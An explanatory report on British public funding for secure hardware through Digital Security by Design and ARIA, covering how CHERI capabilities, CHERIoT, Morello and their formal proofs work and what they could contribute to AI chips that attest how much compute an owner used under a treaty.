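# Digital Security by Design and ARIA: British public funding for secure hardware, and its use for AI chips

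## The two British programmes and what an AI chip would have to guarantee

The British government has funded more secure computer hardware through Digital Security by Design (DSbD) and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). DSbD was a programme that ran from 2019 to 2025 and turned CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions), a research design for safer processors, into chips that engineers could test. ARIA is a standing agency that funds high-risk research, including work on tamper-resistant hardware and on mathematical proofs that software and hardware are correct. Both are relevant to whether a chip that trains AI models could give outsiders trustworthy evidence of what its owner did with it, a problem that has arisen with the growth of AI.

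DSbD ran through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the umbrella body for public research funding. The government put in £70 million and expected at least £117 million from industry, according to UKRI's *Final Impact Evaluation Report* (2025), written by the consultancy RSM. Processors still follow designs from the 1970s that do little to stop a faulty program from accessing memory it shouldn't. The case for public money was that the market was deadlocked. Chip makers would not build safer processors without software for them, software developers would not write for processors that did not exist, and customers, mostly unaware of the risk, asked for neither. DSbD tried to break the deadlock by paying for the hardware first. Arm, whose designs are in most mobile phones, built an experimental processor and board with CHERI, named Morello, and universities and companies then received boards to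 work on. When the programme closed, no product on the market used the technology.

ARIA came later and works differently. Parliament created it by an Act of 2022, on a model that *Ex-DARPA director to lead UK moonshot factory ARIA* (Lewin, 2025) traces to DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) sponsors ARIA, but individual programme directors choose the subjects, pick the teams and may stop projects that disappoint. ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026) says that by March 2026 it had 15 programmes and had spent £152.3 million in a year, up from £30.7 million the year before. Most of this goes to biology, climate, materials and other fields far from computer security. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes the largest relevant programme, worth £59 million, as an effort to have AI agents produce machine-checked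 proofs about critical software and hardware. ARIA also commissioned a design study for AI chips that can prove how they are used, published as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025). Two of its four authors, David Dalrymple and Nora Ammann, have each directed Safeguarded AI, so the study is best read as a proposal by people who want such chips built.

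The main dates are these.

- 2010: The University of Cambridge and SRI International, a Californian research institute, began CHERI with DARPA money. Watson, Moore and colleagues, in *Arm releases experimental CHERI-enabled Morello board*, put DARPA's support at more than $30 million.
- 2014: Arm joined the work.
- 2019: The government announced DSbD in January. In the autumn Arm announced Morello, and Watson, Moore and colleagues expected boards from 2021.
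- 2022: Boards reached British companies and universities, and the ARIA Act passed.
- 2023: ARIA opened.
- 2025: DSbD's last research project ran to May. That month DSIT announced up to £3 million for companies developing CHERI chips and up to £1.5 million for a partner to find first customers, as it set out in DSIT's *CHERI technology for cyber security* (2025). In November ARIA dropped a planned part of Safeguarded AI because commercial AI had advanced faster than it expected.
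- 2026: A DSIT-funded deployment programme for CHERI planned to start its first projects in April and to run until March 2030. In May ARIA turned Safeguarded AI towards cybersecurity.

### The basic terms

An AI accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic for training and running AI models. Most are graphics processors (GPUs), and a large data centre holds many thousands of them. Small processors on the same chip or board start the accelerator, control its power, load programs and manage encryption keys. The software on these processors is called firmware. It runs beneath the operating system, so whoever controls it also controls much of the information available to the rest of the machine.

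Much firmware is written in C, a programming language that leaves programmers to manage memory by hand. Mistakes in this are called memory-safety bugs. For example, a firmware routine might set aside 64 bytes for an incoming message, read the message's length from the message itself, and copy that many bytes. If a sender declares a length of 80 and attaches 80 bytes, the last 16 overwrite whatever lies next to the reserved space. If the neighbouring bytes hold the address at which the processor will continue when the routine ends, the sender can choose what the processor does next. Another common mistake is to keep using a piece of memory after releasing it, when it may already hold someone else's data. CHERI is designed to counter both mistakes by replacing plain addresses with capabilities, which are addresses that carry their own limits and that the processor checks at each use.

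DSIT cites research from Google and Microsoft that attributes 70% of vulnerabilities to such bugs. The companies studied their own software, so the share in an accelerator's firmware could be higher or lower. DSIT also gives two examples of the cost. In the WannaCry attack of 2017, which caused $4 billion of damage, attackers deliberately exploited a bug. The CrowdStrike outage of 2024, which caused direct losses of $5.4 billion, was an accident in which a faulty update crashed machines around the world. For an AI chip whose reports a rival has to believe, the main danger is deliberate exploitation, as in WannaCry.

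Several protections depend on digital signatures. The holder of a private key can compute a signature on a piece of data, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. A chip's root of trust is the small component that must be correct for all its other security checks to work, typically a little unchangeable code and a private key in the silicon. In secure boot, the root of trust's code runs first when the chip powers on. It checks the manufacturer's signature on the next piece of firmware and starts that piece only if the signature is valid. Each piece then checks the next in the same way, up to the operating system.

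Secure boot protects the machine, but an outsider needs attestation to check which firmware it has loaded. The outsider sends the chip a fresh random number, which prevents the owner from replaying an old answer. The chip's root of trust computes a hash of the loaded firmware (a short string that changes completely if any byte of the firmware changes), combines it with the random number, and signs the result. The outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's record of genuine chips and compares the hash with that of a firmware version whose source code they have read. In the basic scheme, the hash covers the firmware only as it was loaded. If somebody then uses a memory-safety bug to take over the running program, the chip can go on producing valid attestations for code that no longer controls it.

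A trusted execution environment isolates part of a processor and its memory so that even the operating system and the machine's administrator should be unable to read what is inside. It also uses attestation to let a remote customer check which program is running there. Cloud companies sell this as confidential computing.

Formal verification can prove, with a computer checking each step, that no message of any length makes the message routine above write outside its 64 bytes, whereas a test tries only some messages. The proof shows that a mathematical model of the program or circuit meets a stated specification. If the specification is wrong, or the model leaves out something that the real chip does, the device can still fail even though the proof is valid.

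### Why anyone would want proof from a chip

Petrie and colleagues argue that advanced AI may bring dangers on the scale of nuclear weapons, and that a state that holds back alone would give its rivals an advantage. Each state would therefore want to see that the other is holding back too. Suppose two states agree not to train any model with more than X arithmetic operations, counted in FLOPs (floating-point operations). Either could open its data centres to the other's inspectors, but inspectors who see enough to count the operations may also see how the model works, which is the secret both states most want to keep. An arbiter that both trust would solve this, but great powers would find it very hard to agree on one.

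The proposal is to let the hardware do the arbiter's job. If chip *i* spends c_i operations on a model, and S is the set of chips that took part, the claim to prove is

Σ_{i ∈ S} c_i < X.

Each chip would keep its own count. The chips would then exchange counts over encrypted links and publish one signed statement that the total is below X, without revealing the total or anything else about the model. Petrie and colleagues also describe a stronger claim, that no model above the limit has ever been trained on a given set of chips. A rival would want the stronger claim, because with only the first, a state could report truthfully on a small model and keep quiet about a large one.

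The inequality depends on every c_i being true and on S containing every chip that took part. No chip can establish the second condition, because a chip cannot detect an undeclared data centre. Petrie and colleagues propose monitoring chip factories and keeping an international register of powerful chips to cover this gap.

In their simple game-theoretic model, such an agreement is stable if detection is fast enough to keep a cheater's chance of winning the race at 75% or less, the parties put the chance of catastrophe from uncoordinated development at 10% or more, and they value victory at no more than about one and a half times the existing balance of power. On a simple reading, if the balance of power has a value of 1 and both defeat and catastrophe have a value of 0, a cheater can expect about 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01, or roughly the value of keeping the agreement. Verification lowers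 the 0.75, because a rival who notices sooner leaves the cheater a smaller head start. The thresholds are illustrative at best, because the inputs are guesses about how governments would see their own interests and winner-take-all payoffs are a crude picture of a contest between states.

Petrie and colleagues concede the main objection, that the elaborate hardware may be unnecessary if the states concerned trust each other enough to make do with site visits, rewards for whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. But the hardware also has smaller uses that need no treaty. A company might have to show an export-control authority that its chips are still where it declared them to be, or a customer might want evidence that nobody planted a hidden behaviour in a model during fine-tuning.

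### Two attackers

How secure such a chip is depends on who is trying to defeat it. A remote attacker can only send it data, such as a malformed network packet or a malicious model file. The owner wants to keep this attacker out as much as the manufacturer does, and so patches the firmware and locks the building.

In the treaty example, the attacker is the owner, who holds the chip and wants it to issue false reports. He can send it bad data more easily than an outsider could. He can also install his own firmware, feed the chip false information about the work it is doing, open the package and probe the wires, or disturb the power supply while the chip checks a signature. He has as much time as he likes and may have bought spare chips to practise on. Makers of payment cards and games consoles have long defended devices against the people who hold them, but those attackers were mostly criminals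 and hobbyists. Petrie and colleagues want enclosures that resist a determined state. A state that also makes the chips could alter them in the factory, so the proposal includes supervising the supply chain and destructively examining sample chips.

### Five conditions

For a rival to accept the statement that a training run stayed below X, five conditions have to hold together.

1. Nobody can hijack the firmware. Failure: the owner sends the counting processor an overlong message that overwrites part of its program, and from then on it signs totals that are too low.
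2. An outsider can tell which firmware is running. Failure: the owner installs a version that halves every count, and the inspectors, having no signed fingerprint to compare, accept its reports as those of the agreed version.
3. The firmware and the circuit do what their specification requires. Failure: the agreed firmware keeps its count in a 32-bit register that returns to zero every 4.3 billion operations, so the total is wrong although nobody has cheated.
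4. The owner cannot alter the hardware undetected. Failure: technicians open the chip, extract its private key, and use an ordinary computer to sign any report they please.
5. The measurement supports the claim. Failure: every chip counts correctly, but the owner stops a long training run halfway, restarts from the saved result, and declares the second half to be a separate model.

A memory-safety bug also violates the specification, so the conditions on hijacking and correctness overlap. However, a defence can meet one without meeting the other. A CHERI processor can block the overlong message even if the programmer's mistake is still there, but it will not stop the counter from returning to zero. A proof of correctness could catch the faulty counter, but it would not help against someone who has extracted the key. A remote attacker has few openings apart from the firmware, whereas the owner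 can attack whichever of the five conditions is weakest, so great strength on one does not make up for weakness on another.

The measurement condition is the least like an engineering problem. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches software for security holes. The computation may be the same whether the user means to repair the holes or exploit them, and secure hardware cannot distinguish the two uses. Counting operations is easier, which is one reason to start there, but it still requires an agreed rule about where one model ends and the next begins.

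Watson and colleagues describe CHERI's aims as fine-grained memory protection and the division of software into compartments, so that a break-in at one point does not spread. It was not designed to meet the conditions an AI chip would have to meet. They first ran ordinary software on Morello: a UNIX operating system, a remote-login program and a web browser engine. *CHERI Secure by Design Managed Deployment Programme* (Ravishankar, 2026) lists four projects in the government's follow-up, due to begin in April 2026: a device that isolates the displays of high-security workstations, a module that protects satellite positioning and timing, controllers for flexible electricity demand, and equipment for local power networks. None is for AI chips. CHERI's relevance to accelerators is limited to the condition on hijacking, because the small processors that manage an accelerator run C code of the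 sort that CHERI protects.

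## How CHERI works, and the boards built to test it

In a C program, a pointer holds a memory address, which on an ordinary processor is only a number. A program can add to it, copy it out of a network packet or compute it from scratch, and the processor will read or write wherever the result points, within the coarse limits that the operating system sets for the whole program. The number doesn't record which object the programmer meant. CHERI adds that information to the pointer. *An Introduction to CHERI* (Watson, Moore and colleagues, 2019) describes a design in which every read, write and instruction fetch must go through a capability.

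### The fields of a capability

On a 64-bit processor a capability takes up 128 bits of memory, twice the size of an ordinary pointer. Norton (2023), in *CHERIoT*, gives the widths of its fields:

- Address, 64 bits: the place that the capability currently points to. The program may change it, for example to step through an array.
- Bounds, 31 bits: the start and end of the stretch of memory that the capability opens, in compressed form.
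- Permissions, 18 bits: what the program may do there, such as read data, write data, load other capabilities or run the contents as code.
- Object type, 15 bits: normally a neutral value. Any other value marks the capability as sealed, which means that a program can hold it and pass it on but cannot use or change it.

Each register and each 16-byte slot of memory has a 129th bit, the validity tag, which is kept outside the memory that programs can address. When a program stores a valid capability in a slot, the hardware sets the slot's tag. When the program writes ordinary data over any byte of the slot, the hardware clears the tag. Reading or writing through an untagged capability causes an exception, a fault that stops the program and passes control to a handler. An attacker therefore cannot forge a capability by sending a message that contains its exact bit pattern, because the message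 arrives as untagged data. The hardware writes a capability and its tag in a single step, according to CTSRD-CHERI's *Architectural rules for capability use*, so one thread cannot put arbitrary bytes under a tag that another thread has just set.

Standard memory chips have no room for these extra bits, so Watson and colleagues set aside a protected part of the memory, less than 1% of it, for a table of tags. Their first version of the table caused a good deal of extra memory traffic. In the later version, a bit in an upper layer shows whether a whole region contains any capabilities, so the memory controller can skip the lower layer for regions that contain none, such as those full of images or video.

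The bounds need compressing because two full addresses beside the pointer would make a capability four times the size of an ordinary pointer. Compression works because a pointer nearly always lies inside its object or close to it, and so shares its leading digits with both bounds. The scheme is simplest in CHERIoT, the version of CHERI for small microcontrollers that Amar, Chisnall and colleagues (2023), in *CHERIoT*, designed. It stores two 9-bit numbers, B and T, and an exponent e. From these and the address a, the processor recovers

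base = (⌊a / 2^(e+9)⌋ + c_b) · 2^(e+9) + B · 2^e

top = (⌊a / 2^(e+9)⌋ + c_t) · 2^(e+9) + T · 2^e

where top is the first address past the end of the object, and the corrections c_b and c_t (−1, 0 or 1) deal with objects that straddle a multiple of 2^(e+9). Take a 64-byte buffer at address 10,304. With e = 0, B = 64 and T = 128, the processor computes ⌊10,304 / 512⌋ = 20, so the base is 20 · 512 + 64 = 10,304 and the top is 10,368, exact to the byte. Objects of up to 511 bytes always fit exactly. Larger ones must start and end on multiples of 2^e. A buffer of 5,000 bytes needs e = 4, so the allocator (the code that gives out memory) has to round it up to 5,008. Amar and colleagues put the average waste from this rounding at 0.19%, against 12.5% for earlier attempts to fit CHERI onto 32-bit chips.

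C programs sometimes move a pointer slightly outside its object and back again. The 64-bit format allows this, according to CTSRD-CHERI's *CHERI capabilities*, but the capability still gives access only to memory within its bounds. CHERIoT's format allows less of this in exchange for more precise bounds, and any address below the base makes the capability invalid.

### Narrowing without widening

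Two rules govern what software may do with capabilities. A valid capability can come only from another valid capability, through an instruction made for the purpose. And if a program derives a capability c′ from c, then

[base′, top′) ⊆ [base, top) and permissions′ ⊆ permissions.

Software can narrow a capability but cannot widen or forge one. On some processors, trying to widen one causes an immediate exception, while on Arm's it produces an untagged capability that fails when first used. The Cambridge and SRI team has machine-checked proofs of both rules for an early version of the design.

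Watson and colleagues conclude from these rules that the set of memory a piece of code can reach cannot grow until control passes to another part of the system, whatever instructions the code runs. That set consists of all the memory the code can reach through its registers and through anything it can load using them.

At power-on, the processor clears all tags in memory and gives the firmware capabilities for the whole address space. The firmware passes narrower capabilities to the boot loader, which does the same for the operating system, and so on down to applications. How finely memory is protected therefore depends on how much each stage narrows the capabilities it passes on. A boot loader that gave the full-range capability to every later program would break neither rule, but those programs would be hardly safer than on an ordinary chip.

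Norton adds that none of CHERI's guarantees relies on a secret. This matters when an attacker has the chip, because with unlimited attempts they could eventually guess a secret value.

### A message of 80 bytes

Suppose the management processor on an accelerator board receives firmware updates over a network. Its update routine obtains the 64-byte buffer at address 10,304 and copies the incoming message into it without checking its length. A sender sends 80 bytes.

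On an ordinary chip the last 16 bytes go to addresses 10,368 to 10,383 and may give the sender control of the processor.

On a CHERI chip, the allocator holds a capability for its whole pool of memory and derives one from it for this buffer, with bounds of 10,304 and 10,368 and no permission to run the contents as code. The copying loop writes through this capability, and the first 64 bytes go in as before. Byte 65 would go to address 10,368, which is outside the bounds, so the processor raises an exception before writing the byte, and the sender gains no control.

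The outcome depends on where the software set the bounds. If the buffer is one field of a larger record and the bounds cover the whole record, the 16 extra bytes overwrite the next field without a fault. If that field held a capability, the write clears its tag, and the program stops when it tries to use the capability. If it held a plain number, such as a running total, the sender has changed the number. Compilers can close this gap by setting bounds on individual fields, with some loss of compatibility.

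When a bad write causes a fault, the processor stops it before it takes effect, so a handler can usually abandon the message that caused it and let the device carry on. *CHERIoT RTOS* (Amar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the memory protection units on cheap microcontrollers, which mark out only a few large regions and detect an overflow only when it reaches a region's edge, after it has corrupted the data in between. The paper acknowledges that an attacker who repeats the message often enough can keep the device busy recovering. On an AI chip that reports its own use, this would cause missing reports, which an inspector can notice more easily than false ones.

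### Compartments and sealed calls

Bounds do not protect against every bug in the message parser. For example, if the update format contains small commands, a mistake could let a sender run commands meant only for the manufacturer without touching memory outside the bounds. Amar and colleagues design for the worst case, in which an attacker can run any instructions inside one compartment of the program.

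Their operating system, CHERIoT RTOS, gives each compartment capabilities for its own code and data, for part of the stack (the running thread's scratch memory), and for whatever other compartments pass to it. Suppose the attacker knows that the chip's private signing key is in another compartment, at address 20,480. To read the key, he needs a capability that covers that address. The parser has none, and the rules on narrowing prevent him from making one from those it has. On an ordinary microcontroller without memory protection, he would need only the address.

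Compartments still have to work together, and sealed capabilities allow this. The parser may need another compartment to write a checked update to permanent storage. It holds a sealed capability that stands for that one function. Unsealing it requires a second capability, which belongs to a small piece of trusted code called the switcher. The call then goes like this:

1. The parser passes the sealed capability to the switcher, together with the arguments of the call.
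2. The switcher unseals it and looks up where the function starts, how many arguments it takes and how much stack it needs.
3. The switcher records where to return to, in memory that neither compartment can reach.
4. It clears every register that holds no argument, cuts the stack capability down to the unused part, fills that part with zeros and jumps to the function.
5. When the function finishes, the switcher wipes the stack again, clears all registers except those with results, and restores the parser's own capabilities.

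The parser can enter the storage compartment only at the start of a function that this compartment offers, so it cannot jump past a check into the middle of the code. No leftover capabilities leak in either direction. Larger CHERI processors can make such calls with a special instruction. The caller presents two sealed capabilities, one for code and one for data, and the processor unseals them and jumps only if their object types match. This prevents a caller from running one compartment's code on another's data.

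Isolating the key does little good if the parser can call the function that signs reports, because an attacker who controls the parser could request a signature on a false total. The designer has to make sure that only the compartment that counts operations can call the signing function. CHERIoT RTOS helps because, when engineers build the firmware, the linker produces a report of which compartments may call which functions and access which devices. A program can check the linker's report against a policy, such as allowing exactly one compartment to call the signing function, without access to all the source code. This would give an inspector a practical way to review firmware that a company will not show in full, provided the inspector can tell that the chip runs the firmware the report describes.

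Passing data between compartments is another weak point, because the receiver might keep a capability and change the data later. CHERIoT's permissions let the caller prevent this by passing a capability that the receiver cannot keep after the call ends, or one that gives read-only access to the data and to anything reached by following pointers in that data.

Amar and colleagues illustrate the benefit with the backdoor in liblzma, a compression library. An attacker gained the right to publish new versions and planted code that replaced an encryption function used by remote-login software on some Linux systems. On CHERIoT RTOS, the library would sit in its own compartment with no capability for the encryption code, and any new network access would appear in the linker's report. This is inferred from the design, as nobody ran the attack. CHERIoT RTOS does not yet support the loading mechanism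 the real backdoor exploited.

The isolation depends on four pieces of software, which Amar and colleagues assume to be free of bugs. The loader sets up the compartments with full authority and then erases itself. The switcher is about 355 instructions long, the scheduler has 1,600 lines of code and the memory allocator has 3,100. These three have limited powers after start-up, so a faulty scheduler could stop a thread from running but could not read its data. DSIT's *CHERI adoption and diffusion research* (2024), whose researchers consulted DSbD's advisers, found that compartments are a less settled technology than bounds checking.

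### Memory that changes hands

A program can keep a pointer to memory that has been freed. Suppose the firmware frees the 64-byte buffer after handling a message, but a copy of the buffer's capability remains in a table. The allocator later gives the same 64 bytes to the compartment that prepares usage reports. The old capability still has its tag and its bounds still cover those bytes, so any code that holds it can rewrite the report before it is signed. This is a use-after-free error, and bounds and tags alone do not prevent it.

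The remedy is revocation, in which the system finds every capability for the released memory and clears its tag before the allocator reuses that memory. This search is reliable because CHERI's tags show where all the pointers are, whereas on an ordinary processor a pointer looks like any other number. Software can only narrow a capability's bounds, so every copy of the old capability still has bounds inside the released block, however much a program has altered it.

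Searching all of memory after every release would be far too slow on a large computer. Instead, the allocator puts released blocks in quarantine and searches for capabilities to many of them at once, using the memory management unit, the hardware that gives each program its own view of memory. Until the search ends, an old capability can still reach the quarantined block's old contents, but never a new owner's data, so in the example an attacker could reread the finished message but not alter the report. In 2019 the UNIX system of Watson and colleagues had this protection for user programs, but not for its own kernel or the stack.

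CHERIoT uses a stricter method. Each 8 bytes of the memory pool have one revocation bit, which takes 1.56% extra memory, and the allocator sets these bits when it releases a block. Whenever the processor loads a capability from memory, it looks up the bit for the capability's base address and clears the tag if the bit is set, so old capabilities are useless as soon as the release is complete. A separate circuit scans memory when the processor is not using it and removes the old capabilities so that the allocator can reuse the space. Amar and colleagues estimate that a simple version of this circuit needs about 1.5 milliseconds to scan a megabyte at 250 MHz. CHERIoT also marks pointers to the stack so that a program can store them only on the stack, and the switcher wipes them when a call returns.

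### Morello

Arm built Morello to test whether CHERI could fit into a fast commercial processor. It added CHERI to its Neoverse N1, which major cloud providers run in their servers, to produce a multi-core chip on a 7-nanometre process. According to Watson and colleagues, the chip reached its target speed of 2.5 GHz. Their full software ran on early boards within weeks of the first chips reaching Arm in Cambridge, and Arm worked on a version of Android.

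Large computers run a lot of old software, so Morello also accepts programs that use plain addresses. A default data capability constrains every load and store that such a program makes (Moore 2025, *About CHERI*). This confines the program as a whole but doesn't set bounds on its individual objects, so an overlong message can still overwrite the data next to it. Full protection requires recompiling the program.

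In a data centre, a processor like Morello would act as the host machine that feeds work to the accelerators. A trustworthy count of a chip's operations depends more on the small controllers next to its arithmetic units, and Morello is far too large for that role.

### CHERIoT, Sonata and Symphony

CHERI Alliance's *CHERI or CHERIoT* explains that CHERI is an abstract model that designers can add to many kinds of processor, and that CHERIoT is one concrete version of it. Microsoft developed CHERIoT for 32-bit devices with less than 256 KiB of memory, using RISC-V, an open instruction set. A CHERIoT capability is half the size of Morello's, with a 32-bit address, 22 bits for the bounds, 6 for permissions, 3 for the object type and one spare bit. The designers saved space by leaving out combinations of permissions that no program needs. For example, no capability can permit both writing and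 execution, so an attacker cannot write code into a buffer and run it through the same capability.

CHERIoT has no memory management unit, and capabilities are its only means of isolation. This makes the timing of memory accesses predictable, which matters for a controller that must react to a voltage or temperature within a fixed time. The basic operating system has 25.9 KB of code and 3.7 KB of data.

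Microsoft built the main version, CHERIoT-Ibex, from Ibex, a small open-source processor core. lowRISC, a non-profit company that grew out of Cambridge University, maintains Ibex. *Sonata*, a lowRISC presentation (van der Maas, 2025), gives the core's size as 57,000 gates without protection, 81,000 with a conventional memory protection unit and 90,000 with CHERIoT. The core is a small part of a whole chip, so CHERIoT takes up only about 1% of the chip's area, against 0.6% for conventional protection. Amar and colleagues also found that CHERIoT needed slightly under 10% more gates than conventional protection, in a different manufacturing process. Both estimates come from people who develop the core, but they agree fairly well.

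DSbD paid for the Sonata board, which lets engineers try the core. The processor runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure by loading a file. It therefore runs at only 40 MHz, according to lowRISC's *Helping you integrate CHERIoT in embedded systems*, whereas the designers estimated 330 MHz for a manufactured chip. The rest of the system, including the bus that carries the tags and the circuit for revocation, is also open source. One of the board's exercises shows how to let only particular compartments access a piece of hardware, which a controller that sets an accelerator's power would need to do. By November 2025 lowRISC had distributed 125 boards to companies and universities.

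Symphony was the more ambitious plan. Sunburst Project's *Technical Details* describes it as combining CHERIoT-Ibex with OpenTitan, an open-source root-of-trust chip whose development lowRISC coordinates. OpenTitan would provide secure boot and similar services, and CHERIoT would run the application. lowRISC's *Symphony system* describes how a cut-down Sonata would use devices from OpenTitan on an existing FPGA board. The plan seems to have stopped early. Ecosyste.ms' *lowrisc/symphony-system*, an index entry for the code, dates the last change to January 2024, less than two months after the first. According to Semiconductor Digest, the project later turned to an open chip design that reuses many of OpenTitan's parts around a CHERIoT core.

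CHERIoT is much closer than Morello to what a trustworthy AI chip would need. A root of trust or a management controller is a small processor that runs a fixed set of C programs, handles messages from outside and guards a few keys. Van der Maas (2024) points out in *Sonata* that makers of embedded devices usually control all the software and can recompile it for capabilities, whereas server makers cannot expect their customers to do so. The same holds for the firmware inside an accelerator. CHERIoT-Ibex and OpenTitan's processor are also both versions of Ibex, though OpenTitan's lacks CHERI. Amar and colleagues ran the reference code for a trusted platform module, a security chip that stores keys and signs reports about a computer's start-up, in a CHERIoT compartment with very few changes. None of the CHERIoT boards has an accelerator attached, so the case for using the design in AI chips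 rests on these similarities.

### Where the protection ends

CHERI cannot check whether a calculation is right, so it does not stop a counter from wrongly returning to zero or an update routine from accepting a firmware signature it should reject. Compartments limit how far the effects of such errors spread, but they do not prevent the harm from a false total if the error is in the compartment that does the counting.

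CHERI also does not establish which firmware a chip is running. At power-on, the processor gives the full-range capabilities to whatever firmware is installed. If the owner has installed a version that halves every count, that version gets the capabilities, and the compartments then protect it from interference as well as they would protect an accurate one. Secure boot and attestation have to deal with this, which is why the Symphony plan included OpenTitan. CHERI can make attestation more useful, though, because it makes running firmware much harder for an attacker to take over.

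The design does not protect against someone who can probe the chip. Amar and colleagues exclude physical attacks, and they assume that the processor has no bugs and no side channels (leaks through timing, power use and the like). When Morello came out, Watson and colleagues still listed attacks that exploit a processor's guesses about which instructions come next among the problems to work on. Tags are stored bits, so where they are kept in ordinary memory chips, an owner with access to the wires between processor and memory could set a tag or widen the bounds of a stored capability, unless the chip also encrypts and authenticates what it stores there. CHERIoT-class devices usually have their memory on the same chip as the processor, so the owner would first have to open the package, and might then find it simpler to read out the signing key than to alter the memory.

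## Proofs about CHERI processors and what they leave out

CHERI's protection depends on every instruction obeying the rule that software can narrow a capability but never widen or forge one. Arm's manual for the architecture Morello is based on has about 8,200 pages, and the Morello supplement adds 1,200. If the specification omits a check from a single instruction, an attacker can use that instruction to get around the checks in all the others, and every chip that follows the specification has the same flaw. Tests can't cover every program an attacker might write, so the CHERI team turned to proof.

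### An instruction set as a mathematical model

A processor's state s consists of the contents of every register, every byte of memory and every tag. An instruction-set architecture, written as a model, defines which state follows from s for each instruction, without describing circuits or a clock. For an instruction that loads one byte through a capability, the model specifies checks, in order, that the capability has its tag, is not sealed, permits loading and covers the address. If all the checks succeed, the next state is s with the byte copied into a register. If one fails, an exception handler is about to run in the next state.

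*Rigorous engineering for hardware security* (Nienhuis, Joannou and colleagues, 2020) uses such a model of CHERI-MIPS, the first version of CHERI, which extended the older MIPS instruction set. The model covers some 180 instructions in about 7,000 lines of a language much like an ordinary programming language. Tools turn this text into an emulator, which boots a UNIX operating system in about four minutes, and into definitions for Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. The team tested its hardware against the emulator, so the theorem is about the same model the engineers worked from.

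Writing the rules out precisely exposed mistakes in the English documentation before anyone had proved anything. The documentation ruled out "broadening" a capability's rights but left unclear whether unsealing counted. Another passage wrongly implied that a trusted supervisor program loses access to its own memory when it takes control.

### What the theorem states

Let R(s) be the set of capabilities that code can reach from state s. It is the smallest set that satisfies four rules:

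1. R(s) contains every valid capability in the ordinary registers. It contains those in registers reserved for system software only if the code can reach permission to use them.
2. If R(s) contains an unsealed capability that permits loading capabilities, it also contains every valid capability stored within that one's bounds.
3. If R(s) contains a capability, it contains every narrower version of it.
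4. If R(s) contains a capability and the authority to seal or unseal it, it contains the result.

The theorem is that if a processor gets from state s to state s′ by running any sequence of instructions within one compartment, then

R(s′) ⊆ R(s).

Nienhuis and colleagues deduce that if no capability in R(s) permits writing to memory address a, then a holds the same value in s′ as in s. Suppose an attacker has taken over the compartment that parses messages on an accelerator's management chip, and the running total of operations is stored at address 24,576. If the compartment can reach no capability that covers that address, no program the attacker runs there can change the total.

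*Verified Security for the Morello Capability-enhanced Prototype Arm Architecture* (Bauereiss, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) proves the theorem for Morello under several conditions. The theorem holds only until an exception or a call through a sealed capability passes control to code with other capabilities. The mapping from the addresses that programs use to physical memory must stay fixed, because an operating system that changed it could give an old capability access to someone else's data. Two privileged features must also be off: external debuggers, and experimental instructions that can put a tag on arbitrary bits. A remote attacker would struggle to turn these on, but the owner of an AI chip could plug in a debugger unless the manufacturer had permanently disabled the port.

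### Why it holds, one instruction at a time

If the theorem holds for one instruction, it holds for any number, since each step leaves R the same or smaller. Bauereiss and colleagues reduce the single step to four properties that every instruction must have:

- Any valid capability that it writes to a register comes from capabilities available to it, by narrowing, sealing or authorised unsealing. The only exceptions are the controlled jumps into other code.
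- The same holds, without exceptions, for any valid capability that it writes to memory.
- It uses privileged registers only if the running code has permission.
- It reads or writes memory only through an available capability with a tag and the right bounds and permissions.

An instruction can use only the capabilities it reads from registers or loads from memory through another capability. These are in R(s) by the first two rules of the definition, and any capability the instruction makes from them is in R(s) by the other two. The code can therefore reach no capability in the new state that it could not reach before.

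Most instructions never touch a capability's fields, and automated tools can check them with little help. The hardest case is the function that narrows bounds. Because bounds are compressed, the processor must round a large range outwards to multiples of some power of two, and the proof must show that the rounded range stays within the original one. Suppose the requested bounds must be rounded to multiples of 16. The original range encloses the requested one, so the original bounds must already be multiples of 16. Rounding the requested start down to a multiple of 16 therefore can't take it below the original start, and the same argument applies to the end.

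### Effort and bugs

The CHERI-MIPS proof took about three person-years, out of roughly 120 for the whole CHERI project. It has 33,000 lines, about half generated by scripts, and covers an early, uncompressed capability format. The Morello proof took much more work. Arm's specification has 62,000 lines and 409 instructions, and its Isabelle translation has 210,000 lines. Two people spent 24 person-months on the main proof, after 23 person-months of preparation, and testing took another 17. Isabelle takes about three and a half hours to check the proof. One lemma about bounds relies on a separate automatic solver, whose answer Isabelle did not recheck.

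While working on proofs about CHERI-MIPS, the team found one instruction that could write a byte past the permitted region and another that could read data without permission. The instruction for calling another compartment exposed an unsealed capability for that compartment's code. The work also led the team to a security flaw in its own operating system. If a program triggered an error immediately after such a call, its error handler received the other compartment's private data capability. The team removed the instruction-set feature that made this possible.

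Bauereiss and colleagues found that narrowing some capabilities in Morello could change the upper digits of their bounds, and that a branch could alter a sealed capability. They also found that an instruction that zeroes blocks of memory lacked its capability checks. On an AI chip, an attacker confined to the message parser could have used that instruction to reset a count of operations to zero.

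Arm fixed all the reported bugs. The researchers worked from weekly snapshots of its specification, so Arm could correct some of the bugs before finalising the architecture and the hardware. The complete proof came after the first boards. Bauereiss and colleagues date the boards to January 2021, and work on the proof continued until July of that year.

### What "formal verification" of Morello covers

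RSM's final evaluation of DSbD for UKRI, published in July 2025, refers to the "formal verification" of the Morello platform, which comprises a processor, a surrounding chip, a board and software. Bauereiss and colleagues verified only the instruction set specification, so "formal verification of the Morello architecture" would be accurate. They state that they did not address whether Arm's hardware implements the specification correctly. They also left out the interrupt controller, which the instruction set does not define, and the interaction of several cores, although Morello has more than one. They expect the omission of multicore interaction to matter little as long as the hardware writes a capability and its tag in a single step.

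Testing links the theorem to the silicon. The researchers generated an emulator from their model and ran a large collection of Arm's tests on it, leaving out those that needed features the specification does not fully model. The emulator matched Arm's simulator on 98.1% of them. The researchers attributed most of the differences to features missing from the specification and found none that affected the theorem. They also used the model to generate new tests, which Arm ran before it sent the chip for manufacture. A couple of the errors these exposed were also present in one of the Morello implementations. The testing is useful evidence about the chip, but it could miss a hardware flaw that appears only in a rare combination of events.

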